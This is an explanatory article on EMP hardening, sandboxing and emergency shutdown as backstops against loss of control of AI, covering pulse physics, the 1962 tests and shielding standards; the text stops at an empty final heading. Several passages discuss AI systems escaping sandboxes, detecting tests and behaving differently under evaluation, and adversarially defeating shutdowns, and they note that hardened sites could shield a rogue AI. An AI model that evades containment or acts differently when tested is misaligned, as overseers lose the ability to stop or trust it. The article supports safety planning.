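# Electromagnetic-pulse hardening and layered containment as backstops against advanced AI

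## What hardening and containment are meant to do

In AI safety, a backstop is a measure meant to limit harm if the main safeguards fail. Those safeguards are the training that shapes a system's behavior, the tests that developers run before release, and supervision by people and software while the system is in use. Some proposed backstops are ordinary engineering, such as running an AI system on computers with no outside connection, or giving a data center (a building that houses large numbers of servers) several independent ways to shut down. The most extreme proposal is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to disable the machines that an AI system runs on. The explosions would produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a brief burst of electromagnetic energy that can induce damaging voltages in wires and electronics.

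Engineers have worried about electromagnetic pulses since the Cold War. They respond by hardening equipment, which means building or altering it so that it keeps working through a pulse. People who plan for AI emergencies have adopted hardening for purposes that sometimes conflict.

Hardening and containment are meant as backstops against loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The difficulty of regaining control is the main criterion. A chatbot that threatens a user has misbehaved, but its operator can quickly take it offline, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish such cases from loss of control.

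Definitions of loss of control vary a little. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, leaves out the cost condition and requires only that AI systems act outside human control in ways their developers or users did not intend. Vermeer calls a system responsible for such an event a rogue AI but considers only catastrophic cases, so the practical difference is small. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, keeps the wording of Bengio and colleagues but separates cases where control is extremely costly to regain from cases where regaining it is impossible. People need a plan for regaining control in the first case, but no emergency measure helps in the second, where the only useful work is what people did beforehand to keep the situation recoverable.

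Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities it would require, including evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. That judgment predates the breaches of AI test environments that became known later in the year.

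### Pulses, and how engineers measure protection

Electromagnetic pulses come from several sources, which differ in reach. In 2019, the National Coordinating Center for Communications, a unit of the US Department of Homeland Security, issued its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* for owners of essential equipment. According to the guidelines, a nuclear weapon that explodes 15 miles or more above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can cover a region or even a continent. A nuclear burst at ground level affects electronics across a city or the area around it. An electromagnetic weapon used close to its target threatens a single site, such as a data center or an electrical substation. Solar storms are another source. Their charged particles make the Earth's magnetic field fluctuate,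 which drives currents through long conductors on the ground.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) has three parts, and equipment that survives one may not survive another. The earliest, E1, lasts less than a microsecond. Gamma radiation from the nuclear explosion ionizes atoms in the upper atmosphere, producing a radio pulse that cables and power lines pick up as antennas would (Luzetsky, 2025, *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*). The field changes within nanoseconds, too fast for an ordinary surge protector to respond. E1 is the part that threatens electronics, and the risk depends heavily on the length of the attached cables. A phone in a pocket has a fair chance of surviving, much better than that of a server on a long network cable.

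E2 follows, from about a microsecond to a second after the explosion, and resembles the surge from lightning. Lightning protection should handle most of it, unless E1 has already ruined that protection. E3 is slow and can last for minutes. The expanding fireball, and afterwards the heated upper atmosphere, disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines into transformers. The transformers can overheat, and the grid may collapse.

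A solar storm resembles E3 but produces nothing like E1 or E2. The nuclear E3 may be about three times as strong, but a solar storm can last for hours. A storm can therefore cut power to a data center without directly affecting its processors, though Luzetsky adds that distorted voltage from a disturbed grid may disrupt some sensitive electronics.

Hardening against E1 mostly means blocking every route by which the energy can enter. A metal enclosure blocks the field, and filters and fast surge protectors guard the cables that have to pass through the wall. Metal-free fiber-optic cable carries data without acting as an antenna. Luzetsky, who helped develop a shielding material that the article promotes, considers complete isolation the surest method but the least practical, because so much equipment needs lines in and out.

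Engineers give the strength of a barrier, its shielding effectiveness, in decibels (dB):

shielding effectiveness in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (field outside ÷ field inside)

Every 20 dB of shielding divides the field strength by ten. Vermeer puts a windowless building with metal siding at 20 dB, so equipment inside is exposed to a tenth of the outside field. For systems that can tolerate only seconds of interruption, the National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends at least 80 dB. That much shielding divides the field by 10,000, reducing 50,000 volts per meter outside to 5 inside. These ratios apply to field strength; for power, 20 dB is a factor of 100.

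### Whose equipment stands behind the shield

A shield protects whatever is behind it, but discussions of EMP and AI often fail to distinguish three roles that hardening, or its absence, can play.

One aim is to harden the systems that people depend on. The National Coordinating Center for Communications names medical life support, time-critical air traffic control and the controls of nuclear power plants as civilian candidates for its highest level of protection. Such hardening helps protect these systems whatever the source of the pulse, including one that a government deliberately uses against an AI. It may also make officials more willing to act. Gruetzemacher argues, with food, medicine and electricity in mind, that decision-makers are more likely to authorize a drastic shutdown if they know the damage to society will be manageable.

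Hardening can also protect the AI's own hardware. The same guidelines recommend shielded racks, rooms or whole facilities for critical computers and data centers. A data center's owner has good reasons to follow that advice even without considering AI, since a hostile state might attack or a criminal might park a radio-frequency weapon outside. But if the servers are running a system that has escaped control, the shield protects that system too.

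In the remaining role, people would leave the AI's hardware unhardened so that a pulse could disable it. Vermeer examines using a nuclear pulse this way as a last resort and doubts that it is viable, partly because some shielding already exists. The walls of large computing facilities may weaken a pulse considerably, whether or not anyone designed them to. A rogue AI with shielded robots might also keep operating after the explosion, while the people around it had lost power and communications.

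A shield that protects an AI's servers from an enemy's electromagnetic pulse also protects them from a pulse their own government might use to disable them. A barrier of 80 dB divides the E1 field by 10,000, and a bigger bomb does not make up the difference, because the peak field levels off above a certain explosive yield. Hardening could also keep the servers running if the government used E3 to bring down the grid. For sites that can bear only minutes of interruption, the National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends 30 days of protected power or fuel.

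A data center left unshielded so that a pulse could stop an AI in a future emergency is vulnerable to every other pulse in the meantime, and it may hold hospital records as well as the AI. An owner could instead shield the servers and give human operators a reliable way to switch them off, along with any generators. That seems to me the more natural arrangement for most sites, but it gives up the pulse as a means of stopping the AI and relies entirely on the switch.

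### Keeping a system in, and shutting it off

Containment means keeping an AI system inside a limited computing environment, usually a sandbox, which is a set of computers or software walled off from everything outside. Bengio and colleagues mention sandbox trials as a way for companies to study how a system fails before they deploy it more broadly. The "AI box" is an older thought experiment about whether a superintelligent system could escape such confinement. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts that approach with protecting infrastructure so well that a superintelligent system fails when it tries to do harm. The post's title uses "hardening" in this wider sense, which covers much more than protection against electromagnetic pulses.

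Emergency disconnection, by contrast, means cutting power, network connections or access to stop an AI system that is already running where it should not be. Vermeer gives the example of cutting electricity to a cluster of data centers, and thinks such local measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse wherever authorities can identify the target.

Gruetzemacher's use of "Containment" can be confusing because it refers to stopping an incident already under way, using tools such as kill switches and shutdowns of networks, computing and power. Most of these are forms of emergency disconnection as defined above. The distinction between sandboxing and disconnection matters because they fail in different ways. A sandbox works continuously and may leak without anyone noticing, whereas disconnection can begin only after someone notices the problem and gets permission to act. It must then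 reach every machine running a copy of the AI.

### Layers that fail together

Nobody proposes to rely on a single backstop. Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same protective job, as when a homeowner with a damp cellar buys two electric pumps in case one breaks. But the storm that floods the cellar may also bring down the power line and stop both pumps. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protective layers. Replacing one pump with a gasoline model adds diversity, which means that the redundant layers differ in kind, so one cause is less likely to defeat them all. A single cause could still stop both pumps from working, for example if they empty into the same drain and it is blocked.

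Electricity grid operators commonly plan for the loss of any one major component. On March 13, 1989, a solar storm struck the Hydro-Québec grid in Canada at many points almost simultaneously, causing seven failures in 57 seconds. The grid went from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds, and more than six million people lost power for nine hours. Planning for one failure did little to protect the grid against seven with the same cause. Shared causes are also why planners cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separate layers to estimate the chance that all of them fail. An AI facility could have the same weakness, though less visibly. A power cutoff and a network cutoff look like independent safeguards, but if both take commands from the same management software, whoever controls that software controls both.

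### Four questions for each case

Evidence about backstops comes from bomb tests, buildings, laws, accidents and paper analyses, and it is easy to apply a result from one setting to another where it does not hold. To avoid this, it helps to ask what a measure protects, what it protects against, how the protection was tested, and whether the result changes when an adversary looks for gaps.

If a transformer survives a solar storm, that is some evidence that it can withstand E3, but not that it can withstand E1. Solar storms are frequent enough for engineers to check their models against real events, whereas Vermeer thinks the effects of a HEMP attack are probably unknowable without setting one off. A single shielded room is far easier to assess, but the National Coordinating Center for Communications wants owners of well-protected sites to keep checking the barrier throughout its life, not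 just when the site opens.

Unlike a solar storm, an attacker with an electromagnetic weapon might search for the one unfiltered cable, and such weapons can cover a wider range of frequencies than a nuclear pulse. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for AI. In an accidental loss of control, for instance when many interacting systems outpace their human overseers, the trouble ends once people disconnect the systems from each other. In an adversarial loss of control, the AI adapts and works against each response.

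An adversary can also make a containment test unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which allows them to produce different outputs under evaluation than in deployment. Engineers can measure a steel wall's shielding and trust the figure until a seam corrodes or someone drills a hole for a new cable. But when an AI system stays inside a sandbox during a test, the sandbox may be secure, or the system may not have seriously tried to escape.

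## What electromagnetic pulses have done to electronics

Much of the direct evidence of how a nuclear pulse affects working equipment dates from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union exploded weapons high above the Earth and equipment on the ground failed. That equipment was much simpler than a modern computer, and the records are incomplete. Later evidence comes mainly from laboratories, where engineers can control the pulse but can test only a small part of a power grid or network at a time.

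### Hawaii and Kazakhstan, 1962

At about 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on July 8, 1962, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton device 400 kilometers above the Pacific, near Johnston Island, in a test called Starfish Prime. The flash lit the sky over Hawaii, some 1,445 kilometers away, and streetlights went out in parts of Honolulu. In a Sandia National Laboratories report, *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Vittitoe (1989) reconstructed the failures from newspaper accounts, repair notes and the lighting foreman's memories.

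About 30 strings of lights failed, or about 300 lamps, roughly 1% of those then in service. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. The count is uncertain because the surviving notes list only 23 repaired strings, while the foreman remembered many more. Each repair took about five minutes, and the crews did not keep thorough records.

The part that failed was a fuse-like device wired across the transformer that fed each loop of lamps. It consists of two small lead disks with a thin plastic washer between them. If the voltage across the disks rises too high, a spark jumps the gap and melts some of the lead, and the current then flows through the disks instead of the lamps. Crews filed the disks smooth and put them back. No bulbs broke, and the power company's equipment feeding the circuits was undamaged.

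A rival explanation was that the flash triggered the photoelectric cells controlling the lights, which switched many of them off and on together and overloaded the circuits. Vittitoe rejected this because the cells had built-in delays of several seconds to several minutes, and because an engineer watching from a hillside near Pearl Harbor saw no lights switch.

Other reports from that night are less detailed. Futurescience's *EMP History* mentions that numerous burglar alarms were set off and a telephone company's microwave link was damaged. Vittitoe also lists trouble in the input circuits of radio receivers, and surge arresters that triggered on an airplane trailing a long wire antenna.

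Starfish Prime also ruined satellites, but through radiation rather than the electromagnetic pulse. The explosion left fast electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, where they degraded satellites' solar cells and transistors over weeks and months. In *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010) counted damage to at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks. One was Telstar, the first communications satellite, launched a day after the test. Its command system began to fail about a month later, and ground tests traced the fault to radiation damage in particular transistors. This damage is among the best documented from the test, but it doesn't show what a pulse would do to a computer on the ground.

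In October and November 1962 the Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton weapons over land, at heights of 290, 150 and 59 kilometers. *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998) mentions several effects on systems in Kazakhstan and analyzes one in detail, the failure of a 500-kilometer overhead communications line after the pulse damaged its protective devices. As in the streetlight case, the parts that failed were there to protect the rest of the circuit, and specialists later checked the observed failure against a calculation of the pulse.

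The effects in Kazakhstan are probably a better guide than those in Hawaii to what would happen over a continent. An article in The Space Review pointed out that Kazakhstan's latitude and magnetic field resemble those of the mainland United States, so a similar weapon at a similar height should produce similar electromagnetic fields over the mainland. Hawaii's power lines are also much shorter than the mainland's, so their survival is weak evidence that long lines would survive.

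### How a burst makes a pulse

The fast part of the pulse, E1, begins with gamma rays, which carry only a small fraction of the weapon's energy. The calculation Vittitoe used for Starfish Prime assumed 1.4 kilotons, a thousandth of the yield. The rays travel outward until they reach air dense enough to absorb them, where they knock electrons out of air molecules.

The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons. Because the gamma rays arrive in a short burst, the electrons start almost together and turn in step, so they act as one vast electric current flowing at right angles to the rays. This current radiates like the current in a transmitting antenna, and because the electrons move in step, their signals add up to one sharp pulse.

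The strength of the pulse at a given place depends on the weapon, the local magnetic field and the direction to the burst. At Honolulu in 1962, the calculated peak was 5,600 volts per meter, accurate to within about a factor of two, and the field took 38 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to rise from 10% to 90% of that peak. Engineers now plan for a pulse about nine times as strong. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) gives 50,000 volts per meter with a rise time of 2.5 nanoseconds for the worst-placed point on the ground.

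### From field to voltage

A pulse can enter equipment by conduction, as a surge along a power line or data cable, or by radiation, with the field acting directly on the circuit board inside the device. Luzetsky notes that either route can upset a device or damage it.

For a short conductor, a rough estimate of the voltage is the field multiplied by the length. A piece of metal 1 centimeter long in the worst-case field gives:

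50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts

Five hundred volts is far more than the one volt or so that a modern processor runs on, but it is an upper limit. It assumes that the conductor lies exactly along the field, that nothing around it weakens the pulse, and that no attached circuit lowers the voltage. The voltage also lasts for only a tiny fraction of a second and may deliver very little energy. A building that gives 20 dB of shielding would reduce the 500 volts to 50.

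The same multiplication doesn't work for a long cable. Light travels only 75 centimeters in 2.5 nanoseconds, so the pulse reaches one end of a 30-meter cable well before the other, and the field at any moment varies along the cable. Long cables generally collect more than short ones, but how much more depends on the geometry.

Vittitoe calculated the pulse's effect on one of the failed circuits, on Ferdinand Street in Honolulu. The circuit was a long, narrow loop with two wires 37 centimeters apart, and it happened to point almost straight at the explosion. As the pulse swept along the wires, the voltage it had already produced traveled with it and kept growing. This alignment multiplied the effect by 67. If the line had pointed 30 degrees to one side, with the pulse still arriving at 10 degrees above the horizontal, the factor would have been about 14.

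Working against this, the pulse also bounced off the ground, and the reflection reached the wires 9.5 nanoseconds after the direct wave and largely canceled it. In that time the part of the field that mattered had risen by only about 800 volts per meter. The result was:

800 volts per meter × 0.37 meters × 67 ≈ 20,000 volts

That is the voltage at an open end of the line. Allowing for the rest of the circuit halves it to 10,000 volts, and losses where the wires branch leave about 950 volts at the lead disks. Sparks were likely at 1,000 to 1,200 volts.

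So the pulse was just about strong enough, which fits the fact that most strings stayed lit. The lamps' own supply, alternating at up to 750 volts, could have pushed some circuits past the failure threshold if the pulse arrived at the right point in the cycle. A pulse that rose in less than 9 nanoseconds would have produced more than four times the voltage, and the rise time used for planning today is well below that. Vittitoe does not claim rigor, since nobody knows how many washers were in the failed devices or what other wires hung nearby. *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, the conference version from the year before, had put the voltage above the threshold rather than at it, but it assumed that the transformer was close to the lead disks, when about 13 feet of wire separated them.

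Whether equipment is switched on can matter as much as the strength of the pulse. Vittitoe estimated that the pulse delivered about 56 millionths of a joule to the disks, enough to melt roughly a millionth of a gram of lead. The lighting system's own transformer did most of the melting by feeding 6.6 amperes through the short circuit the pulse had created. If the circuit had been off, the disks might have sparked without staying shorted. The National Coordinating Center for Communications therefore advises owners to unplug power, data and antenna lines from spare equipment, and to turn off idle equipment that they cannot unplug. Unplugging protects equipment better than turning it off because it disconnects the cable as well as stopping the current.

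Brief surges can also be harmless. Each lamp had its own smaller protective device, and the calculated current of about 140 amperes, in a circuit built for 6.6, should have set off many of them, but none failed. Vittitoe's colleagues applied 1,000-volt pulses, five times the maximum rating, to 12 such devices and found no damage, apparently because the pulses ended before the devices could respond. A component's ordinary voltage rating may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it survives E1.

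### Grid equipment in the laboratory

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2019) ran a more systematic three-year study, supported by more than 60 US utilities. Its engineers combined laboratory tests with analysis of the US transmission system, the high-voltage network that carries electricity between regions, using attack scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The study considered a single high-altitude explosion and the combined effects of E1, E2 and E3, according to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from EEI, the utilities' industry group.

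The tests most relevant to computing were on digital protective relays, which are small computers in electrical substations that detect faults and signal circuit breakers to open. If enough of them failed, operators could lose protection and control across a wide area.

Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) reported that the relays were generally resilient when the engineers exposed them directly to the initial pulse, but that voltage surges in the cables connected to substation electronics could damage or disrupt equipment. This fits the arithmetic above, since the conductors inside a relay are short and its case gives some shelter, whereas a control cable running across a substation yard picks up a surge and carries it to the relay's terminals. EPRI concluded that substations need additional protection,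 and tested several kinds as part of the project.

For E2, Horton gives a field of 100 volts per meter and expects no effect on the transmission system. The E3 field is weaker, at tens of volts per *kilometer*, but the voltage adds up along a transmission line. At 40 volts per kilometer, a 100-kilometer line has 4,000 volts driving current through the transformers at its ends.

EPRI found that this could collapse the voltage across a region, but judged the possible damage to large power transformers to be minimal. The length of a blackout depends heavily on that damage, because operators can restart a grid whose transformers are intact, while replacing large transformers is difficult and may take years. Power Magazine reported that the research therefore did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years.

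That conclusion applies only to transmission. Horton, who presented the research for EPRI, told EPRI Journal, in *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, that the team had studied nothing else and did not want people to think it had "solved the HEMP problem". A real pulse would also hit power stations, local distribution lines and customers' equipment at the same moment. EPRI also wanted to test its protective measures in working substations, where cable routes and grounding differ from those in a laboratory.

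### Upset and damage in computers

A pulse can upset a computer or damage it. An upset is a temporary fault, such as a corrupted value in memory or a crash, and the machine works again after a restart. Damage is permanent unless somebody repairs or replaces a part. The failure of Hawaii's streetlights was between the two, because they stayed out until a worker arrived, but the repair took only five minutes with a file.

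A short outage is still dangerous in a hospital or a control room. But upset alone may do very little to stop an AI system, because data centers routinely restart crashed servers without human help. Stopping the system would depend on the share of machines permanently damaged, including the power and cooling equipment that the processors need.

Public evidence from the US EMP Commission's tests does not provide that number. Congress set up the commission to assess the threat, and Radasky and Pry, who had both worked with it, defended it in *Rebuttal to "The EMP threat"* (2010). They report that the commission exposed a wide variety of electronic systems to simulated pulses and measured the levels at which commercial equipment failed. The commission kept the detailed data secret to avoid helping an attacker. Radasky and Pry also assert that modern microelectronics are more than a million times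 as vulnerable as the electronics of the 1960s, but they give no measurement with the figure. Smaller components working at lower voltages are a reason to expect more trouble than in 1962, but they don't establish a factor of a million. EPRI's relays, which also contain microelectronics, mostly withstood direct exposure.

The National Coordinating Center for Communications has modeled the area in which bursts of 30 and 100 kilotons might disrupt devices on a 100-foot Ethernet cable. The cable is a sensible example because the pulse would likely enter the devices through it, but a model of disruption does not show how many devices would need replacing.

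Neither the 1962 tests nor EPRI's relay tests involved AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models, and the results do not transfer easily. An accelerator's low operating voltage makes it more vulnerable, but its metal chassis and the large building around it offer some shielding, and a metal-free fiber-optic link to the next rack would not conduct a surge. The power supply is harder to isolate. Whether an outside surge would reach a processor through the transformers, battery systems and power converters depends on the site, so tests on substation relays are a poor guide.

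### How bad would it be?

Both sides of this dispute accept that a nuclear pulse can damage electronics. Yousaf Butt, a critic of the EMP Commission, accepted in The Space Review in 2010 that US infrastructure is vulnerable to both E1 and E3. The two sides disagree about how far the damage would spread and how long it would last.

In 2017 the commission described electromagnetic attack, cyberattack and a solar superstorm as parts of a threat to the existence of the United States and the survival of most of its population. The deaths would come from a long loss of power, water and food, because the pulse itself does not injure people.

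The best public evidence for the claim that a pulse could kill most Americans concerns the fragility of the grid. Radasky and Pry cite the blackout of August 2003, which began when a high-voltage line touched a tree branch and ended up shutting down more than 200 power plants. A pulse could cause many such faults at once. They add that an E3 field of 1 volt per kilometer is enough to seriously affect a grid, and that even a low-yield weapon could match the fields of the 1989 storm in Quebec. This is a good reason to expect a large blackout, but a weaker reason to expect one that lasts for months. Butt describes the 2003 failure as a one-day event that cost $7 billion to $10 billion, and Quebec had power again after nine hours. For a blackout to kill most Americans, the pulse would also have to destroy equipment that nobody can quickly replace.

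Critics can point to how little happened in Honolulu. Mario Rabinowitz of EPRI observed that the 30 strings that failed were a small percentage of the streetlights and no sign of mass destruction. Vittitoe's analysis weakens this argument a little, because only some circuits had the vulnerable design. A speculative estimate is that perhaps 15% of those circuits failed.

Butt focused on smaller weapons. He thought a 1-kiloton device was the most likely weapon from a new nuclear-armed country. It would do the most harm if detonated at a height of about 40 kilometers, where its E1 field would reach no more than 725 kilometers from the point on the ground below. Serious, lasting consequences would probably be confined to an area the size of a state. He also complained that the commission's public reports did not give the strength of its test pulses, so outsiders could not tell what size of weapon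 the results applied to.

Radasky and Pry have a good reply on coupling: an attacker could detonate the weapon higher and accept a weaker field over a wider area, because a pulse arriving at a shallow angle couples better to long lines. The Ferdinand Street case supports this, at least for lines that point the right way. Radasky and Pry are less convincing on the test data, where they tell readers to be confident that the secret results support the commission's judgment. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. They also cannot check the pair's reports, from Russian sources, of small "Super-EMP" weapons with far stronger fields.

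Some of the commission's supporting material is weaker still. Pry's *Nuclear EMP Attack Scenarios and Combined-Arms Cyber Warfare* (2017), written for the commission, draws heavily on Russian, Chinese and Iranian military writings. These are evidence that foreign officers have thought about such attacks, but not of what a pulse does to a circuit. One of the Chinese articles it quotes claims that the 1962 test overloaded Honolulu's power grid, but Vittitoe found failures only in city-owned streetlight loops.

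The EPRI study reopened the argument in 2019. Members of a group called the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, writing in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), praised the relay tests but rejected the study's methods and conclusions. They warned that relying on them would leave the grid without effective protection if the government did so. There is some reason for caution about both sides. EPRI's members, the companies behind the research, account for about 90% of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States and might have to pay for hardening. On the other side, Radasky founded a company that works on protection against pulses and was a principal author of the National Coordinating Center for Communications guidelines.

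The disagreement is partly about which E3 field to assume. Radasky and Pry cite an international specification with a maximum of 40 volts per kilometer, while under the guidelines, owners of important sites in the continental United States should plan for 85. Doubling the field roughly doubles the current it drives through a transformer, so a transformer that withstands 40 volts per kilometer may overheat at 85. Estimates of how many transformers would fail at once still come from models.

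## Data centers built to withstand a pulse

Pulse damage to the grid matters less to a site that can run on its own power. The US military builds such sites for command posts and communications. Its published rules cover a whole building, including the doors, pipes and power lines, so they are a better guide to hardening an AI data center than tests on single relays or cables.

The US Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), usually called MIL-STD-188-125-1, sets the rules for fixed sites that do urgent work, including data processing centers. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.) A separate, secret document describes the pulse these sites must survive. The department issued a revision of the standard in March 2021, according to GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *High-Altitude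 Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (2021), so some of the 1998 figures may have changed.

### A metal box and its openings

The method is to put nearly everything inside a single strong barrier, a continuous metal shell around the walls, ceiling and floor with every seam closed. The National Coordinating Center for Communications, whose guidelines for civilian owners draw on the standard, recommends welded steel 3 to 6 millimeters thick. Equipment inside needs no special resistance to pulses, which suits a data center because the owner may replace the servers every few years. Engineers only have to keep checking the shell, not each new model of server.

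The shell must generally provide 80 dB of shielding at frequencies up to 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second. The Department of Defense sets separate minimums for radio waves and for low-frequency magnetic fields, which are harder to block.

People, air, water, power and data still have to get through the wall, and much of the standard concerns how to let them through. Air vents exploit the fact that a radio wave fades quickly inside a metal tube that is too narrow for it. In an air-filled tube this happens below a cutoff frequency of roughly:

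cutoff frequency in hertz = 150,000,000 ÷ width in meters

A tube 10 centimeters wide has a cutoff of 1.5 GHz, the lowest that the department accepts. The tube must also be long enough for the wave to fade. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends a length of more than five times the width, which is more than 50 centimeters for a tube this wide. An air vent is therefore a honeycomb of metal cells, each up to 10 centimeters across. No wire may run through the cells, because it would carry the energy inside.

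A corridor large enough to walk through can't keep out the whole pulse without doors. If it is 1 meter wide and 2.1 meters high, it blocks only waves below about 70 megahertz, while E1 contains energy at hundreds of megahertz. The Department of Defense therefore requires two shielded doors, an interlock that keeps at least one of them closed except in an evacuation, and an alarm that goes off if both are open. The corridor must also be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its opening, or nearly 12 meters for one this size. A site short of space can use a shielded vestibule with two doors instead.

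Power lines pass through filters and surge arresters, which divert excess current to the ground. In one test, engineers inject a pulse of 2,500 amperes at the outer terminal, and no more than 10 amperes may emerge inside. The last 16 meters of any line from the public grid must run underground. The site also needs its own hardened generators so that it can operate without the grid. Equipment that cannot function inside a sealed box, such as a radio antenna or an evaporative cooler, stays outside with separate protection.

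Engineers test the barrier in stages. They check the seams as workers close them. Once the shell is complete, with its doors, vents and filters in place, they measure how much it weakens an electromagnetic field. The contractor must correct every defect, and the engineers then retest that part. Once the computers are running, the government normally tests the site for damage or temporary malfunctions. These procedures combine continuous radio fields with strong pulses injected into individual cables. They do not expose the finished building to a full-strength nuclear pulse, so judging whether it would withstand one depends partly on analysis.

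### Protection that fails quietly

A leak in the barrier does not interfere with the computers inside, so the staff may not suspect it. The Department of Defense warns that normal operation may not reveal the barrier's condition, and requires testing and maintenance throughout the life of the site.

Steel corrodes and the floor is hard to inspect, so the National Coordinating Center for Communications suggests a crawl space beneath it. Laying the floor directly on soil instead strongly weakens the currents that a pulse drives over the shell, but prevents inspection of the underside. Doors seal with inflatable gaskets or springy metal fingers along their edges, and exterior doors need protection from corrosion and blown dust. Staff can also undo the protection by propping a door open. The military standard calls for a new acceptance test of the affected area after a repair or a new opening.

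Surge protectors wear out too. One type, common on antenna lines, is a small gas-filled tube that conducts only when the voltage is high. Each surge wears it a little, and it may eventually stop conducting. The line still carries radio signals normally after that, so the failure can go unnoticed. The National Coordinating Center for Communications advises owners to replace these tubes every few years, or after a major thunderstorm with lightning close by. For critical lines at the best-protected sites, it also recommends two surge protectors in series, because one nuclear burst could destroy a single protector and leave the equipment exposed to the next burst. Both protectors still need regular replacement, because two of the same type and age may wear out together.

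Owners can install transmitting antennas outside the shell and receivers inside to catch leaks between full tests. The 2021 revision requires periodic retesting as long as a site is in service.

Public data on how quickly hardened sites lose their protection seem to be scarce. An owner can measure a barrier today but has little basis for estimating the chance that it will fail after five years of neglect. The military can order its own bases to keep testing, but a commercial owner under pressure to cut costs might stop. That owner would probably learn of the mistake only from a real pulse.

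### Four levels for civilian owners

The federal guidelines sort civilian sites by how long an interruption they can tolerate.

| Level | Tolerable outage | Main protection | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days | Lightning-rated surge protectors; spare equipment unplugged | 1 week of fuel |
| 2 | Hours | Surge protectors rated for EMP; fiber-optic cable; better battery systems | As Level 1, with protection from surges on the grid |
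| 3 | Minutes | At least 30 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz | 30 days |
| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz; military tests | 30 days or more, plus an alternative source |

The National Coordinating Center for Communications lists critical data centers among its examples for Level 3 protection. Level 3 calls for 30 dB of shielding, which reduces the pulse's field by a factor of only about 32. It also requires only one shielded door and simpler tests than Level 4. The coordinating center developed Level 4 mainly for presidential support and strategic military missions, and expects few owners to need it.

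The guidelines extend the frequency range to 10 GHz because electromagnetic weapons can operate well above 1 GHz. Vent cells 10 centimeters wide are adequate against a nuclear pulse, but protection against these weapons requires cells about 1 centimeter wide. The smaller cells restrict airflow, so the vent must be larger.

George Baker led the Pentagon program that developed the military standard and also wrote the first version of the guidelines, so similarities between the two are not independent confirmation that either is right.

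### How much shielding is enough?

Suppose that a data center has ordinary metal siding, which gives about 20 dB, and that the worst-case E1 field of 50,000 volts per meter reaches the outside wall. The field inside is then 5,000 volts per meter. The trade publication Interference Technology reported that manufacturers generally design computing equipment to withstand 10 volts per meter. Reducing the field to that level takes:

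20 × log₁₀ (50,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 74 dB

The siding falls 54 dB short of the target. A Level 3 building would also fall well short, because its 30 dB of shielding would leave about 1,600 volts per meter inside. Only a Level 4 building would meet the target.

But 10 volts per meter is a cautious benchmark. The usual test exposes equipment to a continuous radio signal, whereas E1 is so brief that it delivers much less energy at the same field strength. Devices that pass may also withstand stronger fields, since the test doesn't measure the level at which they fail.

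The National Coordinating Center for Communications starts instead from the voltage on cables, and needs far less shielding. Commercial equipment already has to withstand rapid voltage pulses, typically of 500 volts on data lines and 1,000 on power lines, and these pulses have nearly the same shape as those E1 induces. In an unshielded building, the worst case is about 20,000 volts on an indoor cable. Reducing that to 500 volts takes:

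20 × log₁₀ (20,000 ÷ 500) ≈ 32 dB

The field would be weaker at many sites. The center calculates that reducing 4,000 volts on a cable by a factor of four to eight is enough, which an inexpensive surge protector can usually do.

The center's model of Ethernet-connected devices gave similar results. It simulated a 100-kiloton explosion 400 kilometers above the middle of the United States. Without shielding, devices were damaged across 54% of the country's area. With 10 dB of shielding, the damaged area fell to 21%, and with 20 dB it fell to 1.7%, though temporary upsets affected another 6.5%. At 30 dB, the model showed neither damage nor upset.

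The model used failure levels from tests on real equipment, which makes it more convincing than the 10-volt comparison. But it did not cover AI accelerators, and its result depends on the failure threshold. An accelerator that failed at half the current would need another 6 dB of protection. If the reported "Super-EMP" weapons exist and produce 200,000 volts per meter, they would add a further 12 dB to the requirement. For an AI data center that can tolerate a restart, 30 dB looks like a reasonable minimum and 80 dB like a large safety margin.

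### What an AI data center would need

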